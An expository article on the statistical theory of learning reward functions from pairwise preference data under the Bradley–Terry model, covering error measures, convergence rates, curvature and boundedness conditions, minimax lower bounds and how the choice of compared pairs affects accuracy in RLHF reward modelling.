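# How fast rewards can be learned from preference comparisons: conditions, rates and estimators

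## What is estimated from preference comparisons, and what counts as a fast rate?

Preference learning is a branch of statistics and machine learning that estimates how good options are from records of which ones people chose. Each record, called a preference comparison, contains two options and a label for the winner, but no score. The main statistical model is the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Psychologists, sports analysts and students of voting have used it since. It now underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models. Developers collect comparisons between responses, fit a reward function to them, and then train the language model to produce responses with high reward.

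*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models' answers. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The record doesn't include how much better that answer was. A statistician has to estimate this from many such labels, and the practical question is how many labels are needed.

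### From rewards to labels, and back

Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that

P(y beats y′ given x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) is the logistic function.

The probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. As an invented example, one prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 1.5 and −0.5. The table shows the preference probabilities these rewards give with the logistic function, and those they would give if the normal distribution function replaced it.

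| Pair | Reward difference | Probability, logistic | Probability, normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| B over C | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| A over C | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The link function turns a reward difference into a probability. A normal link gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model, and other links allow for ties. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) treats all of these together, with two main requirements: swapping the options must swap the probabilities, and the log-likelihood must be strictly concave in the reward difference. The logistic link can also be derived from a model of how annotators choose. If independent noise from a Gumbel distribution is added to each reward and the annotator picks the larger total, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the Bradley–Terry model. The choice of link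 sets the unit of reward. A difference of 0.5 means a 62% win rate under the logistic link and 69% under the normal link, so a reward error of 0.1 is a different amount of error in the two models.

Rewards are usually estimated from labels by minimising the log loss. A single comparison contributes −log σ(reward of the winner − reward of the loser). With the rewards above, a label that puts A over C has a loss of 0.08, and the opposite label has a loss of 2.58. The maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) is the reward function in the allowed class with the smallest average loss. Stanford's course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* give each comparison's contribution to the slope of the log-likelihood as the observed outcome minus the predicted probability, so surprising labels move the estimate most.

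Now let the reward be linear, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ is a known list of d features and θ holds their weights. The difference between two responses is then

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = θ·z, with z = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′).

The loss becomes −log σ(θ·z) when y wins and −log σ(−θ·z) when it loses. This is ordinary logistic regression with the feature difference z as the covariate and no intercept, and much of its theory therefore comes from classical statistics. In a language model, φ is typically the last hidden layer, and d is large. Liu and colleagues list it as 4,096 for LLaMA 7B. The most cited analysis of this setting, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023), holds φ fixed and estimates only θ. Developers often train the features too, so the linear theory describes a simplified version of what they do.

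### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding 10 to the rewards of A, B and C leaves every probability in the table unchanged. The constant can also differ between prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that r(x, y) and r(x, y) + f(x) produce the same preference distribution for any function f of the prompt. Comparing responses to the same prompt therefore cannot show whether a good answer to one question has a higher reward than a good answer to another, however many comparisons are collected. For many purposes this does no harm, because the same paper shows that the two rewards also lead to the same optimal policy (the rule for choosing responses) under the usual RLHF objective. The scale of the rewards, however, does affect the probabilities. Doubling all three rewards would raise A's win rate over B from 62% to 73%.

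A normalisation picks one member of each family of equivalent rewards. Luo and colleagues require the rewards of all responses to a prompt to sum to zero, which changes the rewards in the example to 1, 0.5 and −1.5. Another common choice, which Fang and colleagues also list, fixes the reward of one reference item at zero. With A as the reference, the rewards become 0, −0.5 and −2.5.

The same problem arises in a different form with features. Any feature that is equal for both responses, such as the length of the prompt, cancels out of z, so its weight has no effect on the likelihood. Zhu and colleagues constrain the entries of θ to sum to zero. This removes exactly the ambiguity when each response has its own indicator feature, because only a common shift in the entries of θ is then undetermined. For general features the constraint may not be enough, and whether θ is unique depends on which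 feature differences occur in the data.

### Six ways to report the error

Suppose that annotators compared A with C and B with C, but never A with B. The true rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and −1.5, and the fitted rewards are 0.7, 0.8 and −1.5. Papers in this area measure this kind of error in at least six ways.

The parameter error is the distance between the fitted and true parameter vectors, which is 0.42 here. This distance depends on the normalisation, and with A as the reference item it is 0.67 for the same two reward functions.

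Reward differences do not have this problem. On the compared pairs, the fit gives 2.2 for A minus C (truth 2.5) and 2.3 for B minus C (truth 2), so each is off by 0.3 and the mean squared error is 0.09. For a linear reward, this error equals (θ̂ − θ)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ), where θ̂ is the estimate and Σ is the comparison covariance, the average of zzᵀ over the data. Zhu and colleagues' main estimation bound is on the square root of this quantity, and is of order √(d/n) for n comparisons with the reward range and confidence level held fixed. Though written in terms of θ, the bound directly controls the error of reward differences on the compared pairs.

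The error can be larger on a new pair. The fitted difference between A and B is −0.1, but the true difference is 0.5. Because the two errors of 0.3 have opposite signs, they add up to an error of 0.6 in the difference.

Excess log loss is the expected log loss of the estimate minus the smallest expected log loss any predictor could reach. The minimum is above zero because the labels are random. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the expected log loss is a constant plus a multiple of the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true preference probabilities to the fitted ones. This divergence is a standard measure of distance between distributions, and the average covers only the compared pairs. In the example, with equal numbers of both comparisons, the true rewards have a loss of 0.317 and the fitted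 rewards 0.321, an excess of 0.004.

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that the estimate puts in the right order. The fit orders both compared pairs correctly but reverses A and B, so it scores two out of three. Ranking responses correctly is a weaker requirement than recovering their reward values. Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that correct ranking is the requirement that matters, since any increasing transformation of the true reward ranks responses equally well.

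In practice, accuracy usually means agreement with held-out human labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends this measure alongside calibration and downstream behaviour because raw scores are not absolute utilities. Noisy labels limit how high this agreement can be. If all three pairs are equally common, even the true rewards agree with only 81% of labels, the average of the three probabilities in the table. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) write this maximum as the average of max(η, 1 − η), where η is the probability that the first response wins. They also restate a classical inequality, which says that the shortfall from the maximum is at most √2 times the square root of the excess log loss. Over all three pairs, the fitted rewards have an excess log loss of 0.017, so the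 shortfall can be at most 0.19, and it is actually 0.08.

Regret is the true reward of the best response minus the true reward of the response that the estimate ranks highest, averaged over prompts. The fit selects B instead of A, so its regret is 0.5. If it had ranked C highest, the regret would have been 2.5. The excess log loss on the training comparisons was only 0.004, which was little indication that the fit would select the wrong response.

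### Three claims that share the word "fast"

In learning theory more broadly, a "fast" rate refers to excess risk, the expected loss above the best in the class. In *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning*, van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015) trace "slow" and "fast" bounds to a 1974 book by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. In that book, a classifier's excess risk falls as 1/n if some rule in the class predicts perfectly, and the best uniform guarantee is 1/√n if none does. With log loss, a 1/n rate doesn't require perfect prediction. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) cites the classical result that the MLE in a correctly specified logistic model has excess risk of order d/n once n is well above d. Close to the truth, excess log loss behaves like a squared reward difference, so excess risk of order 1/n is equivalent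 to squared error of order 1/n.

Some bounds for preference data are slower than this. Pukdee and colleagues bound the squared error of reward differences by an expression that contains √(log(2/δ)/n), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. This is an upper bound for very general classes of reward functions, so it isn't evidence that the MLE learns that slowly in a linear model. A squared error of 1/n is also the same as an unsquared error of 1/√n, so one result can be called either "fast" or "standard". *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), for example, calls the corresponding √(d/n) the "standard" rate.

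A much stronger claim is that the unsquared parameter error falls as 1/n, so the squared error falls as 1/n². *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) proves this for preferences without label noise, under restrictive geometric assumptions, and gives a lower bound that matches up to constants and dimension. The estimator also uses responses drawn from the distribution whose parameter it estimates. The 1/n rate improves on the 1/√n error attainable from those responses alone.

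The third claim concerns decisions. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that on the order of 1/ε comparisons are enough to bring a policy within ε of the optimum, so the gap after n comparisons is of order 1/n. The traditional lower bound for reinforcement learning is of order 1/ε². The better rate is possible because the paper's objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Luo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a margin condition, under which near-ties between the best response and its rivals are rare. In the most favourable case of that condition, regret is of the same order as the squared reward error. Neither result requires learning the rewards faster than usual.

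Setting all constants to one, each rate converts into a number of comparisons as follows.

| What has to reach the target | Slower rate | n for 0.1 / 0.01 | "Fast" rate | n for 0.1 / 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared reward-difference error | 1/√n | 100 / 10,000 | 1/n | 10 / 100 |
| The same error, unsquared | 1/n^(1/4) | 10,000 / 100,000,000 | 1/√n | 100 / 10,000 |
| Unsquared parameter error | 1/√n | 100 / 10,000 | 1/n | 10 / 100 |
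| Decision gap | 1/√n | 100 / 10,000 | 1/n | 10 / 100 |

The top two rows state the same claim, one for squared error and the other for unsquared error, and a rate means little without knowing which is being measured. Reaching an unsquared error of 0.01 takes 10,000 comparisons at the rate that is "fast" for squared error, and 100 at the rate that noise-free labels allow. The constants also matter. If the squared error is d/n and d is 4,096, reaching a squared error of 0.01 takes about 410,000 comparisons.

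### Four conditions behind the rates

Realizability means that the true reward lies in the fitted class and the link function is correct. The Bradley–Terry model is quite restrictive. Three responses have three pairwise probabilities, but the model has only two free reward differences to fit them. With ten responses, it has nine differences to fit 45 probabilities. If A beats B 62% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time, the model implies that A beats C 92% of the time. If annotators choose A over C only 80% of the time, no reward function fits all three probabilities, even though the order A, B, C is consistent. With cyclic preferences, as in rock–paper–scissors, no reward function can match even the direction of every preference.

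Coverage describes how well the compared pairs determine the reward differences that matter later. If annotators compared only A with B, we could not estimate the reward of C, however many labels we collected.

Boundedness means that rewards, or reward differences, stay within a known range. Without it, preference probabilities can be so close to 0 or 1 that large changes in reward hardly alter them.

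Curvature is the second derivative of the log loss with respect to the reward difference u, and for the logistic link it equals σ(u)(1 − σ(u)). It is 0.25 for two equally good responses and falls to 0.07 at the difference of 2.5 between A and C. The lower the curvature, the less a wrong reward difference raises the expected loss, so quite different rewards can fit the labels almost equally well. The curvature constant γ is the smallest curvature over the allowed range of u, so bounding that range keeps γ above zero. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) relies on this link between bounded rewards and curvature. For a convex class of bounded rewards, the log loss is strongly convex in the reward differences, so a small excess log loss guarantees a small reward-difference error on the compared pairs.

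## How do curvature and boundedness together give the standard rate?

Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues gives the √(d/n) bound on the MLE's reward-difference error. They adapted an argument that *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) used for items without features. They assume that every feature vector φ(x, y) has length at most L and that the true parameter, written θ₀ from here on, has length at most B. They also restrict the MLE to parameters of length at most B. Their analysis treats the compared pairs as fixed and the labels as independent.

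### The derivation for linear rewards

Let ℓ(θ) be the average log loss of θ on the n comparisons, and let Δ = θ̂ − θ₀ be the error of the MLE. The proof bounds

e = √(Δᵀ Σ Δ),

which is the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward differences on the compared pairs.

The MLE has the lowest loss of any allowed parameter, and θ₀ is an allowed parameter, so ℓ(θ̂) ≤ ℓ(θ₀). Let g be the gradient of ℓ at θ₀. Rearranging and subtracting g·Δ from both sides gives

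ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ₀) − g·Δ ≤ −g·Δ.

The left side is the height of the loss at θ̂ above the tangent plane at θ₀.

Strong convexity bounds this height below by a multiple of a squared distance. The second derivative of ℓ is a matrix, the average of σ(θ·z)(1 − σ(θ·z)) zzᵀ over the comparisons. As long as θ·z stays in the allowed range, the factor in front of zzᵀ is at least γ, so the matrix is at least γΣ in every direction. By Taylor's theorem, the left side is then at least (γ/2)e², so (γ/2)e² ≤ −g·Δ. Zhu and colleagues leave out the ½, which changes only the constant in the final bound.

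The last step is to bound the size of the gradient g. Up to sign, g is the average of (label − true probability) × z, where the label is 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. Each term has mean zero, so the average shrinks like 1/√n. The proof measures the size of g by s = √(gᵀ Σ⁻¹ g), which gives more weight to directions with less data. A label has variance at most 1/4, so the expected value of s² is at most d/(4n). A concentration inequality for quadratic forms then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, s is at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

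By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, −g·Δ is at most s·e. Therefore (γ/2)e² ≤ s·e, and dividing by e gives

e ≤ 2s/γ, which is of order (1/γ) √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

This division by e produces the fast rate. The right side contains a factor of e because the random fluctuations in the loss difference shrink as the estimate approaches the truth. A cruder proof would ignore the gradient and bound the largest gap between average and expected loss over all allowed parameters. That gap is of order 1/√n, so the proof would give (γ/2)e² ≤ constant/√n, and the bound on e would shrink only like 1/n^(1/4).

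Keeping track of the constants for logistic labels gives e ≤ (1/γ)√((2d + 3 log(1/δ))/n). With ten features, 10,000 comparisons, reward differences of at most 2 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.51, about a quarter of the largest allowed difference. Under classical large-sample theory, the typical error in this case is between 0.06 and 0.10. The bound establishes the rate but is too loose for planning how many labels to buy.

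The argument also holds when the loss is only approximately minimised. If the final loss is ε above the minimum, the error bound becomes 2s/γ + √(2ε/γ). The rate stays the same if ε is at most of order d/(γn).

### Lemma 3.1 and its λ term

The lemma measures the error with Σ + λI in place of Σ, where I is the identity matrix. For any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√(Δᵀ(Σ + λI)Δ) ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²),

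where C is a universal constant.

Here λ appears only in the measure of error, not in the loss, so the estimator is unchanged. It accounts for directions in which the compared pairs never differ. Σ is zero in those directions, so Σ⁻¹ doesn't exist. The proof adds (γ/2)λ|Δ|² to both sides of the inequality, as if every direction had a little data. Since θ̂ and θ₀ both have length at most B, |Δ| is at most 2B and the added term is at most 2γλB². Solving the resulting quadratic inequality gives the λB² term.

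In a direction without data, the lemma therefore bounds the error by something of order B at best, which the assumptions already implied. Zhu and colleagues suggest λ = (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n), which makes the two terms under the root equal and so preserves the rate. They allow λ = 0 when Σ is invertible, or when the constraints on θ rule out every direction without data.

The constant γ in the printed lemma is

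γ = 1/(2 + exp(−LB) + exp(LB)),

which is the logistic curvature at a reward difference of LB. This appears to be a slip, and the exponent should be 2LB. Two feature vectors of length L can point in opposite directions, so their difference z can have length 2L, and θ·z can be as large as 2LB. The proof in Appendix B.1 of the same paper uses the range from −2LB to 2LB and arrives at γ = 1/(2 + exp(−2LB) + exp(2LB)). The paper's Theorem 4.2, on rankings split into pairs, also has 2LB. Other papers double the bound in the same way. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, for example, rewards bounded by B give reward differences bounded by 2B.

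The universal constant C cannot absorb this correction, because the correction grows exponentially with LB. When LB = 1, γ falls from 0.197 to 0.105. When LB = 5, it falls from 0.0066 to 0.000045, which makes the error bound 146 times larger. The printed exponent would be right if L bounded the feature differences instead of the features.

Luo and colleagues' analysis has a similar problem. They take the minimum curvature over reward differences no larger than the largest single reward, but their sum-to-zero normalisation allows two responses to have rewards c and −c, which differ by 2c.

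### Where the proof uses the bound on rewards

Without a bound on rewards, γ would be zero, because the logistic curvature has no positive minimum over the whole real line. The last column of the table shows how many comparisons the error bound requires for a given error if reward differences can be as large as the value in the first column. This number is proportional to 1/γ².

| Largest reward difference | Win probability | Curvature γ | Comparisons required, relative to γ = 0.25 |
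|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 1,400 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 30 million |

*Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) bounds this decline with a simple formula, given here in different notation. If reward differences are at most R in size, the curvature is at least e⁻ᴿ/4. Each additional unit of R can thus reduce the curvature by a factor of up to about 2.7. The full reduction carries over into the error bound from the simple argument, but sharper proofs avoid much of its effect.

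*Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) argues that the assumption is mild. Rewards between −5 and 5 allow win probabilities as high as 0.99995, and the paper considers it likely that practically relevant rewards fall in such a range. That is plausible, but the same range gives the curvature in the bottom row of the table, which can make the bound useless at any realistic sample size.

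The proof needs the bound on both the true reward and the estimate. Taylor's theorem uses the second derivative at a point between θ₀ and θ̂, so the curvature condition must hold along the whole line between them. An unconstrained estimate can leave the bounded region. Suppose annotators compare A with C ten times and the true reward difference is 2.5. There is a 45% chance that A wins all ten, in which case increasing the fitted difference always lowers the loss and no finite MLE exists. A constrained MLE sets the difference to the largest value allowed, so the analyst's choice of B determines the estimate. With 100 comparisons, the chance that A wins every one is only 0.04%.

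This suggests that the constraint on the estimate matters less as data accumulate. Li and Xu prove a result of this kind, assuming only that the true reward differences on the compared pairs are bounded. They show that the unconstrained MLE exists and is unique with high probability once the sample size exceeds a threshold that depends on which pairs were compared. With somewhat more data, the estimator attains the best possible rate up to constants and logarithmic factors.

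Shah and colleagues give a short proof that no estimator can have a uniform guarantee on expected error unless the true rewards are bounded. With probability at least 1/2ⁿ, the option with the higher reward wins all n comparisons. The labels are then the same whether the rewards are w, 10w or 1,000w, so no estimator can be close to all of them. This probability stays above zero however large the rewards are, while the possible error has no limit, so the worst-case expected error is infinite.

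Two models can make nearly the same preference predictions even when their rewards are far apart. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) gives an example with two outcomes, in which one model assigns the first outcome probability τ and the other assigns it τ². With τ = 0.01, the implied reward differences are −4.6 and −9.2. With τ = 0.001, they are −6.9 and −13.8. The gap between the models therefore grows from 4.6 to 6.9, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence falls from 0.036 to 0.006. As τ approaches zero, the divergence approaches zero and the gap grows without limit.

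### The condition on other link functions

Little of the derivation is specific to the logistic function. For a link F with F(−u) = 1 − F(u), a comparison contributes −log F(u) to the loss if the first option wins and −log F(−u) if it loses. Shah and colleagues require F to be strongly log-concave on the allowed range, meaning the second derivative of −log F(u) is at least some constant γ > 0 for every u from −R to R. Because the range is symmetric, the same bound holds for −log F(−u), so the condition covers both outcomes.

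The logistic link meets the condition with γ = F(R)(1 − F(R)), its curvature at the ends of the range.

For the normal link, let Φ be the normal distribution function, φ its density (in this passage only), and m(u) = φ(u)/Φ(u). The second derivative of −log Φ(u) is m(u)(u + m(u)). Since m(u) is always positive, u + m(u) is positive when u ≥ 0. When u < 0, it is positive by the standard tail inequality φ(t) > t(1 − Φ(t)) for t > 0, with t = −u. The condition therefore holds on every bounded range, though the curvature now depends on which option wins.

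| Reward difference | Logistic, either label | Normal, favourite wins | Normal, favourite loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.0000074 | 0.97 |

With the normal link, the loss stays strongly curved after an upset even at large differences, but upsets are then very rare. At a difference of 5, the favourite wins 99.99997% of the time. The proof has to cover the less informative label, a win for the favourite, and the curvature for that label falls roughly like R·exp(−R²/2), much faster than the logistic e⁻ᴿ. This is partly because the units differ, since a difference of 5 is a more extreme preference under the normal link. In the logistic model, the gradient terms never exceed 1 per comparison, but under the normal link an upset contributes 2.4 at a difference of 2 and 5.2 at a difference of 5. Shah and colleagues therefore include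 a second constant in their bound.

Some reasonable-looking links fail the curvature condition. If the noise in annotators' judgements has a Cauchy distribution, which makes extreme errors common, then −log F curves downwards when an annotator prefers the lower-reward option and the reward difference is above about 0.43. The log loss is therefore not convex in the reward difference, and the argument fails at its second step.

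Shah and colleagues also simulated the MLE under the normal link, with scores between −1 and 1 and pairs drawn uniformly at random. The squared parameter error fell in proportion to 1/n, matching the theoretical rate. Reward differences were at most 2, so the simulation supports the rate but doesn't test how the error depends on γ when differences are large.

### From reward differences to parameters

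Curvature in the reward difference u implies curvature in the parameter θ only if a wrong parameter produces wrong reward differences, which depends on the comparison covariance. If the smallest eigenvalue of that covariance, λ_min, is positive, the parameter error is at most e/√λ_min. If λ_min is zero, the only bound on the parameter error is the one assumed at the start.

The earlier example with responses A, B and C shows how reward-difference error converts to parameter error. With a separate indicator feature for each response and equal numbers of A–C and B–C comparisons, Σ has eigenvalues 0, 0.5 and 1.5. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to adding the same constant to every reward, which the sum-to-zero constraint rules out. The fitted rewards were too low by 0.3 for A and too high by 0.3 for B. This error lies in the direction with eigenvalue 0.5, so the parameter error of 0.42 is the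 reward-difference error of 0.3 divided by √0.5.

Now suppose 99% of the comparisons are A–C and 1% are B–C. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue drops to 0.015. With a root-mean-square error of 0.3 on the compared pairs, the parameter error can now be 2.5, even though the link function, the reward range and γ are unchanged.

The parameter estimate still converges at rate 1/√n as long as the smallest relevant eigenvalue is bounded away from zero. Without this condition on the data, bounded rewards do not give strong convexity in θ.

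### Noisy labels rule out a faster rate

A better proof or estimator could improve the constants, but not the 1/√n rate. To see why, suppose annotators compare one pair of options n times, and the true reward difference is either a = 1/√n or b = −1/√n. An estimator that does well in general must do well in both cases.

The first step is to measure how different the two cases look in the data. Let Ψ(u) = log(1 + eᵘ), whose second derivative is the logistic curvature. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between a label with reward difference a and one with reward difference b works out as

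Ψ(b) − Ψ(a) − Ψ′(a)(b − a).

This is the remainder in a first-order Taylor expansion of Ψ, as Li and Xu note, so it equals (a − b)² times half the curvature at some point between a and b. The curvature never exceeds 1/4, so the divergence is at most (a − b)²/8. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) has a lemma of the same form, which bounds the divergence by the squared difference between the two inputs to the logistic function.

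Divergences add up over independent labels. Since a − b = 2/√n, the total for n labels is at most n × (4/n)/8 = 1/2. Total variation distance is the largest difference between any event's probabilities in the two cases. By Pinsker's inequality, it is at most the square root of half the total divergence, so here it is at most √(1/4) = 1/2.

Le Cam's two-point lemma completes the proof. Any single estimate has errors in the two cases that add up to at least |a − b|. The distributions of the data overlap by 1 minus the total variation distance, and on that overlap the estimator has no way to tell which case holds. For every estimator, the larger of the two expected absolute errors is therefore at least

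½ × |a − b| × (1 − ½) = 1/(2√n).

*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) also combines Le Cam's lemma with Pinsker's inequality to obtain a 1/√n lower bound in a different problem with binary data.

With 10,000 comparisons, the two candidate differences are 0.01 and −0.01, which give the first option a win rate of 50.25% or 49.75% and an expected 5,025 or 4,975 wins. The standard deviation of the number of wins is 50, as large as the gap between the two cases, so even an analyst who knew these were the only two possibilities would often choose the wrong one. The lower bound on the error is 0.005. The MLE's average absolute error is about 0.016 when the two options are equally good, or about three times the bound.

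The argument requires both candidate differences to lie in the allowed range, which holds once n is at least 1/R². It also requires noisy labels, because if the better option always won, a single label would separate the two cases, the divergence would be infinite and the proof would fail.

In the logistic model, the bound on rewards that lets the MLE reach 1/√n also guarantees this noise. The curvature σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) is also the variance of a label whose reward difference is u, and bounded rewards keep it bounded away from zero.

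With d parameters, the proof needs more than two candidates, but the dependence on n is the same. Li and Xu show that, for large enough n, every estimator has a worst-case squared parameter error of at least order tr(Σ⁻¹)/n. Here Σ is the comparison covariance after the constraints have removed the undetermined directions, and tr(Σ⁻¹) is the sum of its inverse eigenvalues. For some allowed parameter, the error reaches that order with probability at least 1/15, so the bound is not due to rare events. Shah and colleagues prove related bounds that depend on the graph of compared pairs.

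The upper and lower bounds depend on n in the same way but on the reward range differently. The MLE's upper bound contains 1/γ, where γ is the smallest curvature in the range, while the two-point lower bound uses the largest curvature, 1/4. For a single pair with a reward difference of 5, the large-sample standard error of the MLE is about 12/√n. The factor 1/γ in the simple upper bound is 150 at the same difference, so most of that factor comes from the proof rather than from the estimator's actual error.

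## How does the choice of compared pairs change the rate?

The standard bound limits e, the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward differences on the compared pairs. For any other pair, with feature difference v, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|v·Δ| ≤ e √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v).

The second factor depends on which pairs annotators compared, not on their answers. In the earlier example with A, B and C, the factor for A against B is 2, so the error was 0.6 there and 0.3 on the compared pairs. If v has a component in a direction in which the compared pairs never differ, the factor is infinite, however many labels there are. Zhu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which the top-ranked response has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

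When the compared pairs cover every direction, the choice of pairs changes only the factor multiplying 1/√n, but that factor can be very large when there are many items.

### The comparison graph

The effect is easiest to see when each of d items has its own reward and no features are shared. The feature difference z for items i and j then has a 1 in position i, a −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. Let w_ij be the fraction of comparisons that involve items i and j. The diagonal entries of Σ are the fractions of comparisons that involve each item, and the off-diagonal entries are −w_ij. This matrix is the Laplacian of the comparison graph, a network with items as nodes and a link of weight w_ij between each compared pair. For any vector of rewards θ,

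θᵀ Σ θ = the sum over pairs of w_ij (θ_i − θ_j)².

As in the three-item example, Σ has one zero eigenvalue because adding the same constant to every reward leaves their differences unchanged. The next smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, is positive exactly when the graph is connected, meaning that a path of compared pairs joins any two items. Each comparison involves two items, so the diagonal of Σ sums to 2. The d − 1 remaining eigenvalues therefore average 2/(d − 1), and λ₂ cannot exceed this average. Comparing all pairs equally often attains this maximum.

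Shah and colleagues prove two sets of bounds for connected graphs, with the pairs chosen in advance and the reward range held fixed. The first set shows that, once n is large enough, the smallest worst-case expected e² that any estimator can achieve is of order d/n for every connected graph. This order doesn't depend on the graph because the eigenvalues cancel. In a direction with eigenvalue λ, the squared parameter error is of order 1/(λn), and e² weights that direction by λ, so each of the d − 1 directions contributes about 1/n.

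For the squared parameter error nothing cancels. The expected error of the MLE is at most of order

d/(λ₂n),

and, in simplified form, no estimator can have a worst-case error below the order of

max(d², 1/λ₂)/n.

When λ₂ is of order 1/d, the largest order possible, both bounds are d²/n. On a chain, where annotators compare only neighbouring items, λ₂ is of order 1/d³. The upper bound is then d⁴/n and the lower bound is d³/n. Shah and colleagues conjecture that the correct quantity is tr(Σ⁻¹)/n, as in Li and Xu's lower bound, and prove this for a related model in which annotators report noisy numerical differences instead of winners. For a chain, tr(Σ⁻¹) equals (d − 1)(d² − 1)/6, which suggests that d³/n is the true order.

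### Ten items, five ways to compare them

Suppose n comparisons of ten items are spread evenly over the chosen pairs. If annotators compare all 45 pairs, λ₂ is 2/9, or 0.222. If they compare only neighbours on a chain, λ₂ is (2/9)(1 − cos 18°), or 0.011. The upper bound on the squared parameter error is about 20 times larger for the chain, and the bound on the unsquared error is about 4.5 times larger. The chain therefore needs about 20 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

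The actual loss is usually smaller because λ₂ describes only the worst direction of error. For a chain, this is an error that changes steadily from one end to the other. When the items have nearly equal rewards, the MLE's expected squared error in large samples is proportional to tr(Σ⁻¹), which is 3.7 times larger for the chain. The table gives both ratios for five designs. In the star, annotators compare one central item with each of the others. In the barbell, they compare all pairs within two groups of five, plus a single pair that links the groups.

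| Design | Distinct pairs | λ₂ | Upper bound, relative to all pairs | tr(Σ⁻¹), relative to all pairs | Order of squared error as d grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 45 | 0.222 | 1 | 1 | d²/n |
| Star | 9 | 0.111 | 2 | 1.8 | d²/n |
| Cycle | 10 | 0.038 | 5.8 | 2.0 | d³/n to d⁴/n |
| Barbell | 21 | 0.014 | 16 | 2.5 | d³/n to d⁴/n |
| Chain | 9 | 0.011 | 20 | 3.7 | d³/n to d⁴/n |

The star and the chain use the same number of distinct pairs, but any two items in the star are at most two steps apart. The barbell uses more than twice as many pairs as the star and does worse, because only one comparison in 21 compares items from different groups. The differences grow with the number of items. With 100 items, tr(Σ⁻¹) is 34 times larger for a chain than for all pairs, and the upper bound is about 2,000 times larger.

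If annotators make 9,000 comparisons of ten nearly equal items arranged in a chain, and compare only neighbours, each of the nine pairs gets 1,000 labels and the standard error of its reward difference is 0.063. The estimated difference between the two ends of the chain is the sum of nine such estimates, so its standard error is three times as large, or 0.19. If annotators compare all pairs instead, each pair gets only 200 labels. Those labels alone would give a standard error of 0.14, but using the other comparisons as well lowers it to 0.063 for every pair. The all-pairs design is therefore as accurate as the chain for neighbours and more accurate for every other pair.

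Shah and colleagues found the same ordering in simulations with the normal link. The error was lowest for the complete and star graphs and highest for the barbell and the chain. For the complete and star graphs, it scaled as d²/n even when the rewards were chosen to make estimation hard on those graphs. Comparing every pair at least once takes d(d − 1)/2 comparisons, which may be too many, so for small samples they recommend an expander, a sparse graph in which every group of items still has many links to the rest. An expander attains the same d²/n scaling with a number of distinct pairs proportional to d.

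### Connectivity when responses share features

Preference datasets for language models usually have only a few responses per prompt, and annotators compare responses to the same prompt. The graph of individual responses is therefore in thousands of separate pieces. Shared parameters are what connect them, since a comparison on one prompt changes the fitted rewards on others. Pukdee and colleagues define a connectivity degree that covers this case. Let Q be the distribution of responses on which the reward will matter, and let f and g be any two reward functions in the allowed class. The connectivity degree is the smallest possible value of

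The ratio is the mean squared gap between the reward differences of f and g on the compared pairs, divided by the variance of f − g under Q averaged over prompts.

The connectivity degree, λ_conn, is zero if two functions in the class agree on every compared pair but disagree on the target pairs. For two independent draws from Q, the mean squared difference in a function's values is twice its variance, so the mean squared error on target pairs is at most 2/λ_conn times the mean squared error on the compared pairs. The paper's error bound for general reward classes also contains the factor 1/λ_conn.

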